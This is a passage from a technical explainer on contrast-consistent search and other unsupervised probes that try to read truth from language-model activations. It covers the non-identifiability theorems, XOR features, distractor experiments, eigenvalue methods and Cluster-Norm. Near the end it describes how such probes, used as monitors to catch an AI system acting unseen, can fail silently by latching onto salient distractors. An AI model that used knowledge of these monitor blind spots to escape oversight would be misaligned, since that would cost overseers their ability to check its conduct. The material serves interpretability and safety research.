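The loss doesn't change, for the same reason as when the cat probe was reversed. A flip leaves the sum of the two outputs equally far from 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The symmetric confidence loss also stays the same, because it compares the outputs and their complements, and a flip only swaps them. The theorem requires this symmetric version because a flip can change the original confidence loss, as it did for the cat pair.

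The orientation problem is the special case in which every verdict flips at once, so one labeled question is enough to solve it. Theorem 2 allows the verdict on each question to flip separately, and then the label for one question carries no information about any other. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that learning without labels seemingly cannot identify "disentangled" representations, in which each underlying factor of the data has its own variable.

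### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems are about which probes exist. The probe in Theorem 1 could be a lookup table with an entry for each question, whereas CCS trains a weighted sum of activations. Farquhar and colleagues state that they have not proved that training finds an arbitrary probe, or that a linear probe can express it. In their view, the result of training depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever makes it favour one solution over another with equal loss. These include the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the language model, and nobody has a solid argument that any of them favours truth.

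Requiring a probe to be linear does little to limit what it can fit on the training set. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, and 600 contrast pairs give only 1,200 activation vectors, so a linear probe can usually fit even the zero-loss patterns of Theorem 1. But such a probe has only memorised its training data. To work on new questions, it must use a feature that the model encodes in a fairly specific form.

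Suppose the activations contain the feature $h$ along a direction $d_h$ and the answer word along a direction $d_a$. Let $a(x)$ be 0 for the "Yes" half and 1 for the "No" half:

$$\phi(x) = h(q)\, d_h + a(x)\, d_a$$

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so $h$ is the same in both and cancels in the difference. This leaves $\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-) = -d_a$ for every question, and mean normalisation then reduces this constant to zero. CCS classifies by the difference alone, so it cannot use $h$ in this form even though the activations contain it.

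The probe in Theorem 1 has to output $h$ on "Yes" halves and $1-h$ on "No" halves. That is the exclusive-or of $h$ and $a$, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. A linear probe can learn it only if the activations encode the combination along a direction of its own:

$$\phi(x) = h(q)\, d_h + a(x)\, d_a + \big(h(q) \oplus a(x)\big)\, d_\oplus$$

The difference between the halves is now $-d_a + (2h-1)\,d_\oplus$. If $h$ is 1 for half of the questions, normalisation leaves $+d_\oplus$ when $h$ is 1 and $-d_\oplus$ when it is 0. CCS, PCA and k-means search for this kind of two-sided pattern.

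Truth has this form too. A text is true when either the right answer is "Yes" or the text ends with "No", but not both, which is an exclusive-or (XOR). For example, "Are whales fish? No" is true because only the second condition holds. A commenter on the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes the same observation. Stronger normalisation wouldn't solve the problem, because a step that removed every combination with the answer word would also remove truth.

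### Whether models encode such combinations

Some distractors are naturally exclusive-ors. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a character called Alice gives her opinion of a film review before the answer, and the probes learn that opinion. Her opinion is the same in both halves, so it would cancel on its own. But whether the answer matches her opinion differs between the halves. If Alice thinks the review is positive, "positive" matches and "negative" doesn't. The match is an exclusive-or because it occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds: Alice thinks the review is positive, or the answer is "negative".

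Computing this match would help a model predict text, because what comes next often depends on whether a speaker has just agreed or disagreed with somebody. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice.

It is harder to see why a model would encode an arbitrary combination. In another of their experiments, each prompt ended with one of two unrelated words, and many probes learned to detect which. Readers asked how a linear probe could do this with a low loss, given that the word is identical in both halves. Rohin Shah, a co-author, answered that the model encodes the exclusive-or of the word and the answer, along a direction that normalisation doesn't remove. Shah had seen this in plots that the paper doesn't include, and suggested that models do it because having separate directions for $a$, $b$ and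 $a \oplus b$ lets later layers compute any yes/no function of $a$ and $b$ with a weighted sum.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports a test of this claim, which was expected to be false. The test used statements about which country a city is in, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. There is no obvious reason for a model to compute the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not". Yet probes trained with labels could read it from the middle layers of Llama-2-13B with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They still could after the average activation of each group, negated and un-negated, was subtracted from the statements in that group, a step much like the normalisation in CCS.

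In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the same kind of probe scored no higher than 75%. A linear probe can reach that baseline by using the directions for $a$ and $b$ to compute "a or b", which agrees with "exactly one of a and b" in three of the four possible cases. So the combination seems to come from the model's training and not just from the accident of having thousands of dimensions.

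The comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* report less clear-cut results. One researcher tried something similar on a different model with Amazon reviews, and detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. The researcher called this result tentative. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes passed 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. It is still unclear how common these combinations are.

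One commenter suggests that exclusive-or features arise from interference. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, may help carry two features. When both are present, they compete for the head, so the model writes each one slightly differently than when it appears alone. If the difference is systematic, a probe can pick up the exclusive-or of the two features even though the model has no use for it.

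Interference should produce faint directions, and plots of the city statements fit this. "Not" accounted for the first principal component and "Alice" for the third, while the exclusive-or became visible only after about the fifth. But faintness does little to stop CCS from finding these directions, because subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels whatever the halves share, and normalisation removes the effect of the answer word. Only combinations then remain as candidates, and truth is one of them.

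### How much the consistency loss contributes

Methods that don't use the logic of negation score almost as well as CCS, which suggests that this logic contributes little to its accuracy. Scott Emmons noticed in 2023 that two such methods, PCA and bimodal salience search, reached 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS in the original experiments, and he concluded that most of that accuracy came from using contrast pairs. The averages in the earlier table put both slightly above 98%. The gap is also small relative to the 52% accuracy of a useless probe, which PCA beat by 18 points and CCS by 19.

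Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS and PCA question by question. If CCS is right with probability $a$ and PCA with probability $b$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on a fraction $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions. For two methods that are each 80% accurate, that is 68%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every combination of model and dataset they tried. This supports the view that the two methods find similar things, but only weakly, since any two probes on the same activations are likely to fail on the same confusing questions. It doesn't establish that they find the same direction.

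PCA isn't wholly blind to consistency either. For a candidate direction $v$, let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the scores $v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+)$ and $v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ of the two halves. PCA on differences maximises the left side of this identity, and therefore also the right:

$$\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2 = \sum_i (s_i^+)^2 + \sum_i (s_i^-)^2 - 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

The two sums of squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two halves have scores of opposite sign, which resembles consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit Nora Belrose and colleagues with this decomposition. It helps explain why PCA and CCS have similar accuracy, and suggests that Farquhar and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely.

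Roger's tests on new questions cast more direct doubt on the idea that CCS works by finding a consistent feature. The test loss of trained CCS probes was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of the best constant guess. The probes had overfitted, and on new questions they often rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false.

They could still be accurate, because only the comparison between the halves counts. Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" 0.95 and "Are cats mammals? No" 0.90. Its loss on this pair is

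$$(0.95 + 0.90 - 1)^2 + 0.90^2 = 0.72 + 0.81 = 1.53$$

which is more than seven times that of the constant guess. Its averaged prediction is 0.525, though, so it gets the question right. Roger concluded that the strength of CCS is in finding parts of activation space that contain information about the answer, and not in how truth-like its directions are.

Schouten and Bloem removed each half of the loss in turn, on five datasets where the full version works well with Llama-2-7b. The figures are average accuracies over 30 random starts, in percent:

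| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

On these datasets, the confidence loss alone works almost as well as the full loss. A probe can't minimise the confidence loss by outputting 0 for both halves of every pair, because these probes have no offset $b$, and mean normalisation makes the scores of the "Yes" halves average zero, and likewise those of the "No" halves. Unless every output is exactly 0.5, some must be above 0.5.

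The consistency loss performs poorly on its own even when the probe can't use the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of the weight vector and excluded directions along which the training data do not vary at all, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 74%. This is because the activations vary very little along many of the remaining directions. Along such a direction, both outputs are close to 0.5, so they add up to about one and the pair looks consistent even though the probe has found nothing.

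The confidence loss pulls the probe away from these low-variance directions. For weights of a given length, the probe can produce extreme outputs only by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On IMDb, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The confidence loss therefore steers the probe towards prominent features, whether or not they relate to truth.

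### Twenty directions and a single one

Roger also tested whether the CCS solution is unique, using recursive CCS, which draws on an idea of Belrose's. This method trains a series of probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. With probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the second probe was 91% accurate, compared with 92% for the first.

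In a separate experiment, Roger used labels to compute the average activation of true statements and of false ones, then removed the direction between those averages from the data. This lowered CCS's accuracy to about 50%, and supervised probes fell just as far.

The activations hold 20 good directions, yet removing a single direction leaves a linear probe nothing to use, which seems contradictory. A commenter objected that the second result may reflect linear algebra rather than language models, and reproduced it in artificial data. Suppose every activation vector has two entries, which average $(1, 1)$ for true statements and $(-1, -1)$ for false ones, with independent noise in each. A probe can read either entry alone, and the two directions are at right angles. The line joining the averages runs diagonally between them. Removing that diagonal direction makes both groups average $(0, 0)$,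 so neither entry helps a linear probe.

Roger agreed that none of this is specific to neural networks. The effect isn't guaranteed, since a few extreme points can pull the averages away from most of the data, and usable information may then survive the removal. Even so, the ablation is not evidence that the model stores truth along a single direction.

The same arithmetic weakens the opposite reading, that recursive CCS found 20 separate features. Suppose there is just one strong truth signal and each probe aligns with it only roughly, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Removing a probe's direction then leaves the signal at $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} = 0.95$ of its previous length. After 19 removals, 41% of the original length would remain, which might well be enough for another accurate probe. Recursive CCS does establish that many directions can result from CCS training and give good accuracy, so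 a researcher looking for the one the model uses for truth has many candidates.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

The two outputs of a probe without an offset add up to one exactly when the scores of a pair's two halves sum to zero. Fry and colleagues used this to replace the CCS loss with the midpoint-displacement loss, which is based directly on geometry. It involves the angle between the probe's direction and the midpoint of each pair, and the angle between that direction and the displacement from one half to the other. Their modified probes were more accurate even though the outputs clustered around 0.5.

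Schouten and Bloem go a step further and remove the need for gradient descent. They argue that the consistency of a direction means something only relative to how much the activations vary along it. If the scores vary a lot but the sums $s_i^+ + s_i^-$ vary little, the two halves really are cancelling out. One way to measure this is to subtract the variation of the scores from the variation of the sums:

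$$\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 - \sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big] = 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

The best direction makes the right-hand side as negative as possible. For the cat pair, the scores along the second entry are 2.0 and −1.5, with a product of −3.0, while the scores along the first are −0.2 and 0.1, with a product of −0.02. The right-hand side is also the last term in the breakdown of PCA, with its sign reversed, so this method amounts to PCA on differences without the reward for high variance.

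Finding the best direction is a standard eigenvalue problem. If $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the matrices of normalised "Yes" and "No" activations, with one row per question, the solutions are the eigenvectors of

$$M = (X^+)^\top X^- + (X^-)^\top X^+$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The most negative eigenvalue of $M$ belongs to the most contrast-consistent direction, the next most negative belongs to the most consistent direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A computer can find these directions exactly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights.

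The eigenvalue method almost exactly matches CCS where CCS gives the same accuracy from every start, and falls between CCS's worst and best runs where that accuracy varies, with 82% on SNLI, for example. Dropping the reward for variance helps most at the full stop after the answer. On cities, Amazon reviews and comparisons, where PCA was close to chance, the eigenvalue method scored 99%, 93% and 93%. This is evidence for the value of consistency that Emmons's comparison of averages doesn't show. Checking that the two halves of a pair cancel can rule out a prominent but irrelevant feature that dominates the differences.

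It can't rule out a distractor that is itself contrast-consistent, but the eigenvalues may show that one exists. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature. Two stand out on COPA, and the spread is more even on SNLI. Schouten and Bloem find spreads like those on COPA and SNLI on exactly the datasets where CCS is unreliable.

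On COPA, the leading direction separates unpleasant from pleasant endings. The second direction predicts the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. This is an example of Theorem 1 in an ordinary dataset, where the experimenters planted no distractor. Truth and sentiment both fit the objective, and sentiment fits it better. A researcher could see from the eigenvalues that there are two candidates, but would need labels or a look at individual examples to tell which one is truth.

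Researchers can also use the method to look for several features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem wrote each statement about a city in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They found three directions at right angles to one another, for whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains "not". The first feature is again the exclusive-or of the other two, since adding "not" makes a true claim false and a false claim true.

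### Whether truth-like features are few

Burns replied to this objection in 2022, before anyone had proved the theorems. He granted that a model may have several truth-like features, such as what is true and what a person would say is true, but argued that there would be only a few. This is because a language model has little reason to work out whether Bill Gates in particular would believe each sentence it reads, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could then list all the features that pass the consistency test and use a little extra information to pick the right one. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, each the answer to a yes/no question, and thought that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

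Burns also sketched where one bit of information might come from without labels. On questions too hard for any person to answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the beliefs of a more capable model should give a definite answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the premise. Language models can represent many features, and people's beliefs help predict what they write. A model of internet text would benefit from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and what follows from various superstitions. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. A believer in astrology, for example, also holds that if a claim is true, its negation is false. Adding further consistency requirements would therefore not exclude these sets of beliefs.

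Roger's 20 directions are relevant to this dispute but don't settle it. Mixtures of good directions are often good too, so Roger estimated that it would take at least 20 bits to pick one, well above what Burns had in mind. But if the directions are only parts of one signal, it may not matter much which mixture a researcher chooses.

The number of candidates may matter less than both sides suggest. Twenty bits are enough to pick one feature out of a million, and 20 labels are easy to collect if the candidates disagree about questions that people can check. But if two features differ only on questions that people can't check, nobody can supply even the one label needed to choose between them, and two candidates are as hard to separate as a million. Burns's test would rule out a feature that gives uncertain answers where people are unsure, but not one that tracks the beliefs of a confident and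 mistaken group, because those beliefs give definite answers to questions that nobody can settle.

Neither side has much direct evidence on how many such features are active in a model at once. Farquhar's team tried to demonstrate CCS finding a group's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with some mistaken belief. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another, and the team could not tell whose beliefs, if anyone's, the probes had found.

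## How a more prominent feature takes the place of truth

The theorems don't determine which of the many possible features a probe will learn. In practice, this depends largely on prominence. A feature is prominent, or salient, when the activations vary a lot along its direction. The most salient difference between the halves of a contrast pair is usually the answer word, and mean normalisation removes this difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the original method implicitly assumes truth is the next most salient difference.

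### A model with two features

A small model shows what happens when truth doesn't come next. Suppose only two things vary from question to question. One is the right answer, written as $t = +1$ for "Yes" and $t = -1$ for "No". The other is a distractor $s = \pm 1$, such as which of two irrelevant words appears in the prompt. After mean normalisation, the two halves of a pair are

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = -a\,t\,u - b\,s\,v$$

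Here $u$ and $v$ are unit directions at right angles to each other, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two features. The distractor has opposite signs in the two halves because $v$ is the direction for its exclusive-or with the answer word, the only form in which it survives the subtraction. The difference for pair $i$ is then

$$c_i = 2a\,t_i\,u + 2b\,s_i\,v$$

PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most. If $t$ and $s$ are balanced and independent, the variance is $4a^2$ along $u$ and $4b^2$ along $v$. At an angle $\alpha$ from $u$ toward $v$, it is $4a^2\cos^2\alpha + 4b^2\sin^2\alpha$, which never exceeds the larger of $4a^2$ and $4b^2$. PCA therefore returns $u$ when $a > b$ and $v$ when $b > a$.

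If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, the variances along $u$ and $v$ are 4 and 3.24, so PCA finds $u$ and gets every question right. If $b$ rises to 1.1, the variance along $v$ becomes 4.84, so PCA switches to $v$ and its accuracy drops to 50%. The truth signal along $u$ is as strong as before, and a supervised probe still scores 100%.

The score of a probe like this is how often the feature it has learned agrees with the truth. A distractor that is independent of truth agrees half the time, so the probe scores at chance, apart from a small lift from choosing the better orientation. If the distractor agreed with the truth on 80% of the questions, the probe would score 80% and look like a decent but imperfect truth detector, even though it had still learned the wrong feature.

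*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives an example from film reviews, in which a model might encode the exclusive-or of "the review contains the word 'great'" and "the answer is 'positive'". A probe that read this combination would be right about many reviews without any judgment of the review as a whole.

CCS behaves differently in the two-feature model because its starting weights matter. Take a probe without an offset, with weights $\theta_u$ and $\theta_v$ along the two directions. Its weighted sum is $z = a\theta_u t + b\theta_v s$ for one half and $-z$ for the other, so the two outputs always add up to one and the consistency loss is zero in every direction. That leaves the confidence loss, which can approach zero along either $u$ or $v$. Gradient descent enlarges whichever contribution, $|a\theta_u|$ or $|b\theta_v|$, is larger at the start, and shrinks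 the other. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, the share of runs that end up at truth is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b}$$

With $a = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Strength of distractor, $b$ | Accuracy of PCA | CCS runs that find truth | Accuracy of a supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 47% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 100% |
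| 10 | 50% | 6% | 100% |

Each CCS run is either 100% accurate, if it finds truth, or 50% accurate, if it finds the distractor. When the distractor is much stronger than truth, almost no runs find truth. Real activations, however, contain noise and many more features, and the features' directions are rarely at exact right angles. A probe that follows one feature therefore picks up a little of another, which produces accuracies between 50% and 100%.

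### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by comparing ordinary prompts with otherwise identical ones that contained a distractor. They scored each probe twice, once against the right answers and once against the distractor. The second score is needed because a probe that has learned the wrong feature and one that has learned nothing can both score near 50% against the right answers.

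The main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to predict text. The team repeated the tests on T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions.

The first test uses IMDb film reviews. Each prompt gives a review and states that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both prompts in a contrast pair end with the same word, which is unrelated to the review.

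With the ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews accurately. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to around 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated banana prompts from shed prompts with high accuracy. The CCS probes formed two groups, one of which detected the extra word perfectly and came from a substantial number of the starting points. In the two-feature model, the other group would have found the sentiment, but here CCS was near chance on sentiment overall, so many of the remaining probes had presumably learned a mixture or some third feature.

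The activations still contained the sentiment of the review. In a plot of their first three principal components, the points group mainly by "banana" and "shed", and less prominently by sentiment.

Changing the task could reverse the outcome. On DBpedia, where the model chooses between two topics for a text, the right choice lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the difference between "banana" and "shed" lay along the second. PCA and k-means still found the right answer, even though the prompts contained the same two words. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word, depending on its starting weights, much as in the two-feature model. Since the words were the same, the change in outcome probably came from how prominent the answer was relative to them.

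The test favors the distractor in one respect, because the probes read the activations at the last token, which belongs to "Banana" or "Shed" in the modified prompts. A stray word in the middle of a long review would probably be less prominent by the end of the text.

### Alice's stated opinion

The second test uses a character's opinion, which is more likely to appear in a real dataset than "Banana" at the end of half the questions. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and includes the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The line after the review gives Alice's view, positive or negative, which the experimenters chose at random. The text then has the question "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

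On Chinchilla, the label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer fell into two groups, as the two-feature model predicts when the distractor is much stronger than truth. In the plot of principal components, the main clusters followed Alice's opinion, and each contained smaller groups for positive and negative reviews.

The result was similar on T5-11B and on the other datasets. On T5-FLAN-XXL, one mention of Alice's view had too little effect to show the pattern. The experimenters then made Alice more insistent by adding between zero and seven statements such as "She says it's clearly positive." A single statement was enough for the probes to track Alice's view on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but on T5-FLAN-XXL it took several. With five, CCS on that model still sometimes found the right answer.

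Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training on instructions made the model more robust. It had also been somewhat more resistant to banana and shed. A commenter on *Discussion*, the team's forum post about these experiments, suggests that a model trained only to predict human text learns to imitate many different writers, so it has no opinion of its own for a probe to find. Training it to answer as one consistent assistant might create something more like a single point of view. However, one pair of related models is weak evidence for this, and the comment is about reinforcement learning rather than training on instructions.

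The probes may still only be detecting whether the word in Alice's line matches the one at the end, as Farquhar and colleagues caution. The prompt also makes Alice's view unusually useful for predicting the next word, since everyone is supposed to copy her.

### An opinion the text only implies

The third test removes the line with Alice's opinion. Each DBpedia prompt begins with three examples in which Alice names the topic of a text, then gives a fourth text that she hasn't answered yet. In the ordinary version, she gets all three examples right. In the modified version, she gets the one about an album right and the two about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". This introduction is the same for every question, so no word in it can distinguish one question from another.

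Half of the texts were about companies. A probe that identified the correct topic would be right on all the texts, while one that predicted Alice's answers would be wrong on those about companies and right on the rest. To distinguish the two, Farquhar and colleagues used only the non-company texts to decide which side of the probe to label "true".

On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts. They remained accurate on the other texts, so they hadn't simply failed. Pooling all the texts would have hidden this pattern, because Alice is right about half of them. A probe that predicted her answers perfectly would have scored 50%, the same as guessing.

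PCA and k-means mostly split the data by the right answer. The plot of principal components still showed four clusters, one for each combination of the right choice and company or non-company, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that these methods could have split the data by company or non-company instead. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout, and they think its most prominent direction matched the right answer partly by luck.

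T5-11B failed differently. Its CCS probes were right on about 60% of the non-company texts and did much better on the company texts, even with the ordinary prompt. They had apparently learned to recognise companies but not to tell the other thirteen topics apart.

Laurito and colleagues ran the same test on Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Chinchilla, and did not reproduce the effect. Most CCS probes were accurate on the company texts, and none came close to always giving Alice's answer. PCA classified every company text correctly. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, because a smaller model may not represent Alice's implied opinion clearly enough for probes to detect it instead of the correct answer.

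One of their results favors label-free probes. With the anti-capitalist prompt, Mistral's own answers on the company texts fell from 96% correct to 39%, because the prompt asks what Alice says and the model mostly gave her opinion. The probes still identified the right topic from the same activations. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this kind of result, where the output is wrong and the probe is right. But it depended on Alice's opinion being the weaker feature, which nobody could have known beforehand without checking against labels.

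The stated opinion had a milder effect on Mistral too. CCS averaged 56% on sentiment and PCA 68%, but only a few of the CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion. So a distractor can ruin a probe's accuracy without turning the probe into a detector of the distractor. Probes on other models of similar size tracked her opinion more often, though less often than probes on Chinchilla did.

### Distractors in more ordinary data

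In their discussion section, Farquhar and colleagues accept that nobody would add random words to text when using a probe in practice. They worry about patterns that nobody notices. For example, every question in a dataset might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". Canavan and colleagues built tests that come closer to this situation. Using Llama 3.1 8B without chatbot training, they compared CCS and PCA with several ways of prompting the model and with probes trained on an easier, labeled task.

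The first tests use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contains a problem and two worked solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first is more correct than the second. One half of the contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False". The probes use the layer where CCS works best on the unmodified problems. Choosing that layer requires labels and gives CCS an advantage.

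The team then added one distractor at a time, always to a solution picked at random:

- **A professor's opinion.** The prompt adds that the writer isn't sure, but that a professor gave a certain number as the answer. The number matches one of the two solutions.
- **Punctuation.** One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense.** One solution is in the past or future tense and the other in the present.

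The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 points with the altered tense. The comparison also included prompting methods, so the drop was not limited to probes.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but their main evidence for the difference in salience is the drop in accuracy, so the difference can't count as an independent explanation of the drop. A direct test would label each question by the distractor and measure how much the activations vary along the distractor's direction. In the two-feature model, that means comparing $4b^2$ with $4a^2$.

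Rohin Shah gives a reason to expect such an order, though, in a comment on the post about exclusive-ors. He argues that a model gives more room to features that are more useful for predicting text. Knowing whether a solution agrees with an expert's answer helps a lot in predicting what a writer will say next, while knowing the solution's tense helps very little.

The professor test also answers part of the objection to the Alice test. The professor names a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False", so a probe can't succeed by checking whether the last word repeats an earlier one. The model has to connect the professor's number with one of the two solutions and then with the claim about them. It could still do this by matching numbers, without representing what the professor believes.

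Each item in the next dataset, LIAR, has two labels, so the results can show what a method has learned instead of truth, and not only that its accuracy has dropped. LIAR is an existing collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. One label is for factual correctness and the other is for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. One prompt asks whether a statement is politically left-wing, and another, otherwise identical, asks whether it is factually correct.

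Every method's answers fitted the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked about politics, as they should, but almost every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked about facts. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions into one prediction. An 8-billion-parameter model may well not encode whether an obscure political claim is correct, which could explain low accuracy on facts but not why the answers match the political labels.

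A CCS or PCA probe can use a statement's political leaning only in combination with the answer word. The LIAR dataset therefore seems to be a case where such a combined feature is more prominent than truth, even though no one added it deliberately.

Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, produced a similar result with two features related to civility: toxicity and sexual explicitness. Each prompt contained a claim that a comment had one of these features. For every method except one form of prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels, even when the prompt clearly stated a claim about explicitness.

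Distractors can also be more mundane than politics. In another dataset, each item is a sequence of ten commands typed into a computer, and the task is to recognise malicious sequences. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute the low scores on this dataset partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would score close to chance.

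In all of these tests, the researchers knew about the distractor and had labels that showed its effect on the probe. Someone using a label-free probe to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people can't see would have neither that knowledge nor the labels. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure, because nothing in the probe's training would reveal that it had learned to sort by length or politics.

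### Normalising each cluster separately

Mean normalisation removes the answer word because every "Yes" half has it in common. Laurito and colleagues extend the idea to distractors whose identity nobody knows. If an algorithm can sort the questions into groups that share a distractor, then subtracting each group's own average should remove the distractor too. Their method, Cluster-Norm, works as follows:

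1. Record the activations for both halves of every contrast pair, as usual.
2. Average the two halves of each pair into one vector.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster must have at least five members.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" halves from each "Yes" half and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" halves.
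5. Train CCS or PCA on the results from all the clusters together.

The second step is there to protect the truth signal. Return to the two-feature model, and add a direction $d$ for the distractor itself and a vector $g$ for the answer word:

$$\phi(x^\pm) = s\,d \pm (g + a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v)$$

Averaging the two halves cancels everything in the brackets and leaves $s\,d$, so the clusters depend on the distractor and not on the answer. If "Yes" and "No" are right equally often within each cluster, the mean of the "Yes" halves is $d + g + b\,v$ in the cluster with $s = +1$ and $-d + g - b\,v$ in the other. Subtracting each cluster's mean from its "Yes" halves removes the distractor, however large $b$ is, and leaves only the truth term $a\,t\,u$.

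This works only if the averages contain no information about the right answer, a condition Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation. They write that it seems to hold in practice, but it might fail for film reviews. A review's tone is present in both halves of its contrast pair, and the tone determines the right answer. If the algorithm put good reviews in one cluster and bad ones in another, every review in a cluster would have the same right answer, and the subtraction would remove that answer along with everything else the reviews share.

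A distractor that is partly right causes a milder version of this problem. If Alice judges 80% of the reviews correctly, then 80% of the reviews she calls positive really are positive. The cluster's mean therefore includes some of the truth signal, and subtracting it reduces the variance along $u$ by 36%.

Cluster-Norm also leaves combinations of truth and the distractor in place. Suppose the model has a direction for the product $t \cdot s$. Because $s$ is constant within each cluster, this feature matches truth in one cluster and the opposite of truth in the other. A probe that learned it would be right about every banana prompt and wrong about every shed prompt, or the reverse, and would score 50% overall.

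The main results are for Mistral-7B on film reviews, with 50 fits of each probe. Laurito and colleagues used the ordinary normalisation on the test set, because a useful probe has to work on new text that may not belong to any of the training clusters. The figures are average accuracies on sentiment, in percent:

| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
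| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The large gains on random words suggest that the salience explanation is correct, at least for that test. The first principal component of the differences separated the two words with ordinary normalisation, but separated good reviews from bad ones with Cluster-Norm. The probes still scored 13 to 17 points below the supervised ceiling.

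When the distractor was Alice's opinion, CCS gained 21 points and PCA only one. Across six models of up to about eight billion parameters, Cluster-Norm usually helped, but less with the opinion than with the random words. On Phi-2, one of the smallest models, it made probes trained on the opinion data perform worse. It made no difference when accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt and there was no distractor to remove.

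Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. They used only one dataset and a different language model, so their result doesn't refute the earlier ones, but their test is more realistic.

The structure of the data may explain the difference. The random words and Alice's stated view each take just two forms, and each form appears in the same words in half of the prompts, so it makes sense that the averages would fall into two groups. The professor, however, names a different number for nearly every problem. The prompts share only a relation between that number and the two solutions, since it matches either the first or the second. The problems also differ in many other ways, and a clustering algorithm could easily group them by subject or length instead. Each cluster would then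 contain both kinds of prompt, and subtracting its mean would not remove the professor's opinion. A researcher who already suspected that the opinion was a distractor could sort the prompts by hand and normalise each group, but Cluster-Norm was meant for distractors that nobody has thought of.

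## How prompt wording, token position and layer change the result

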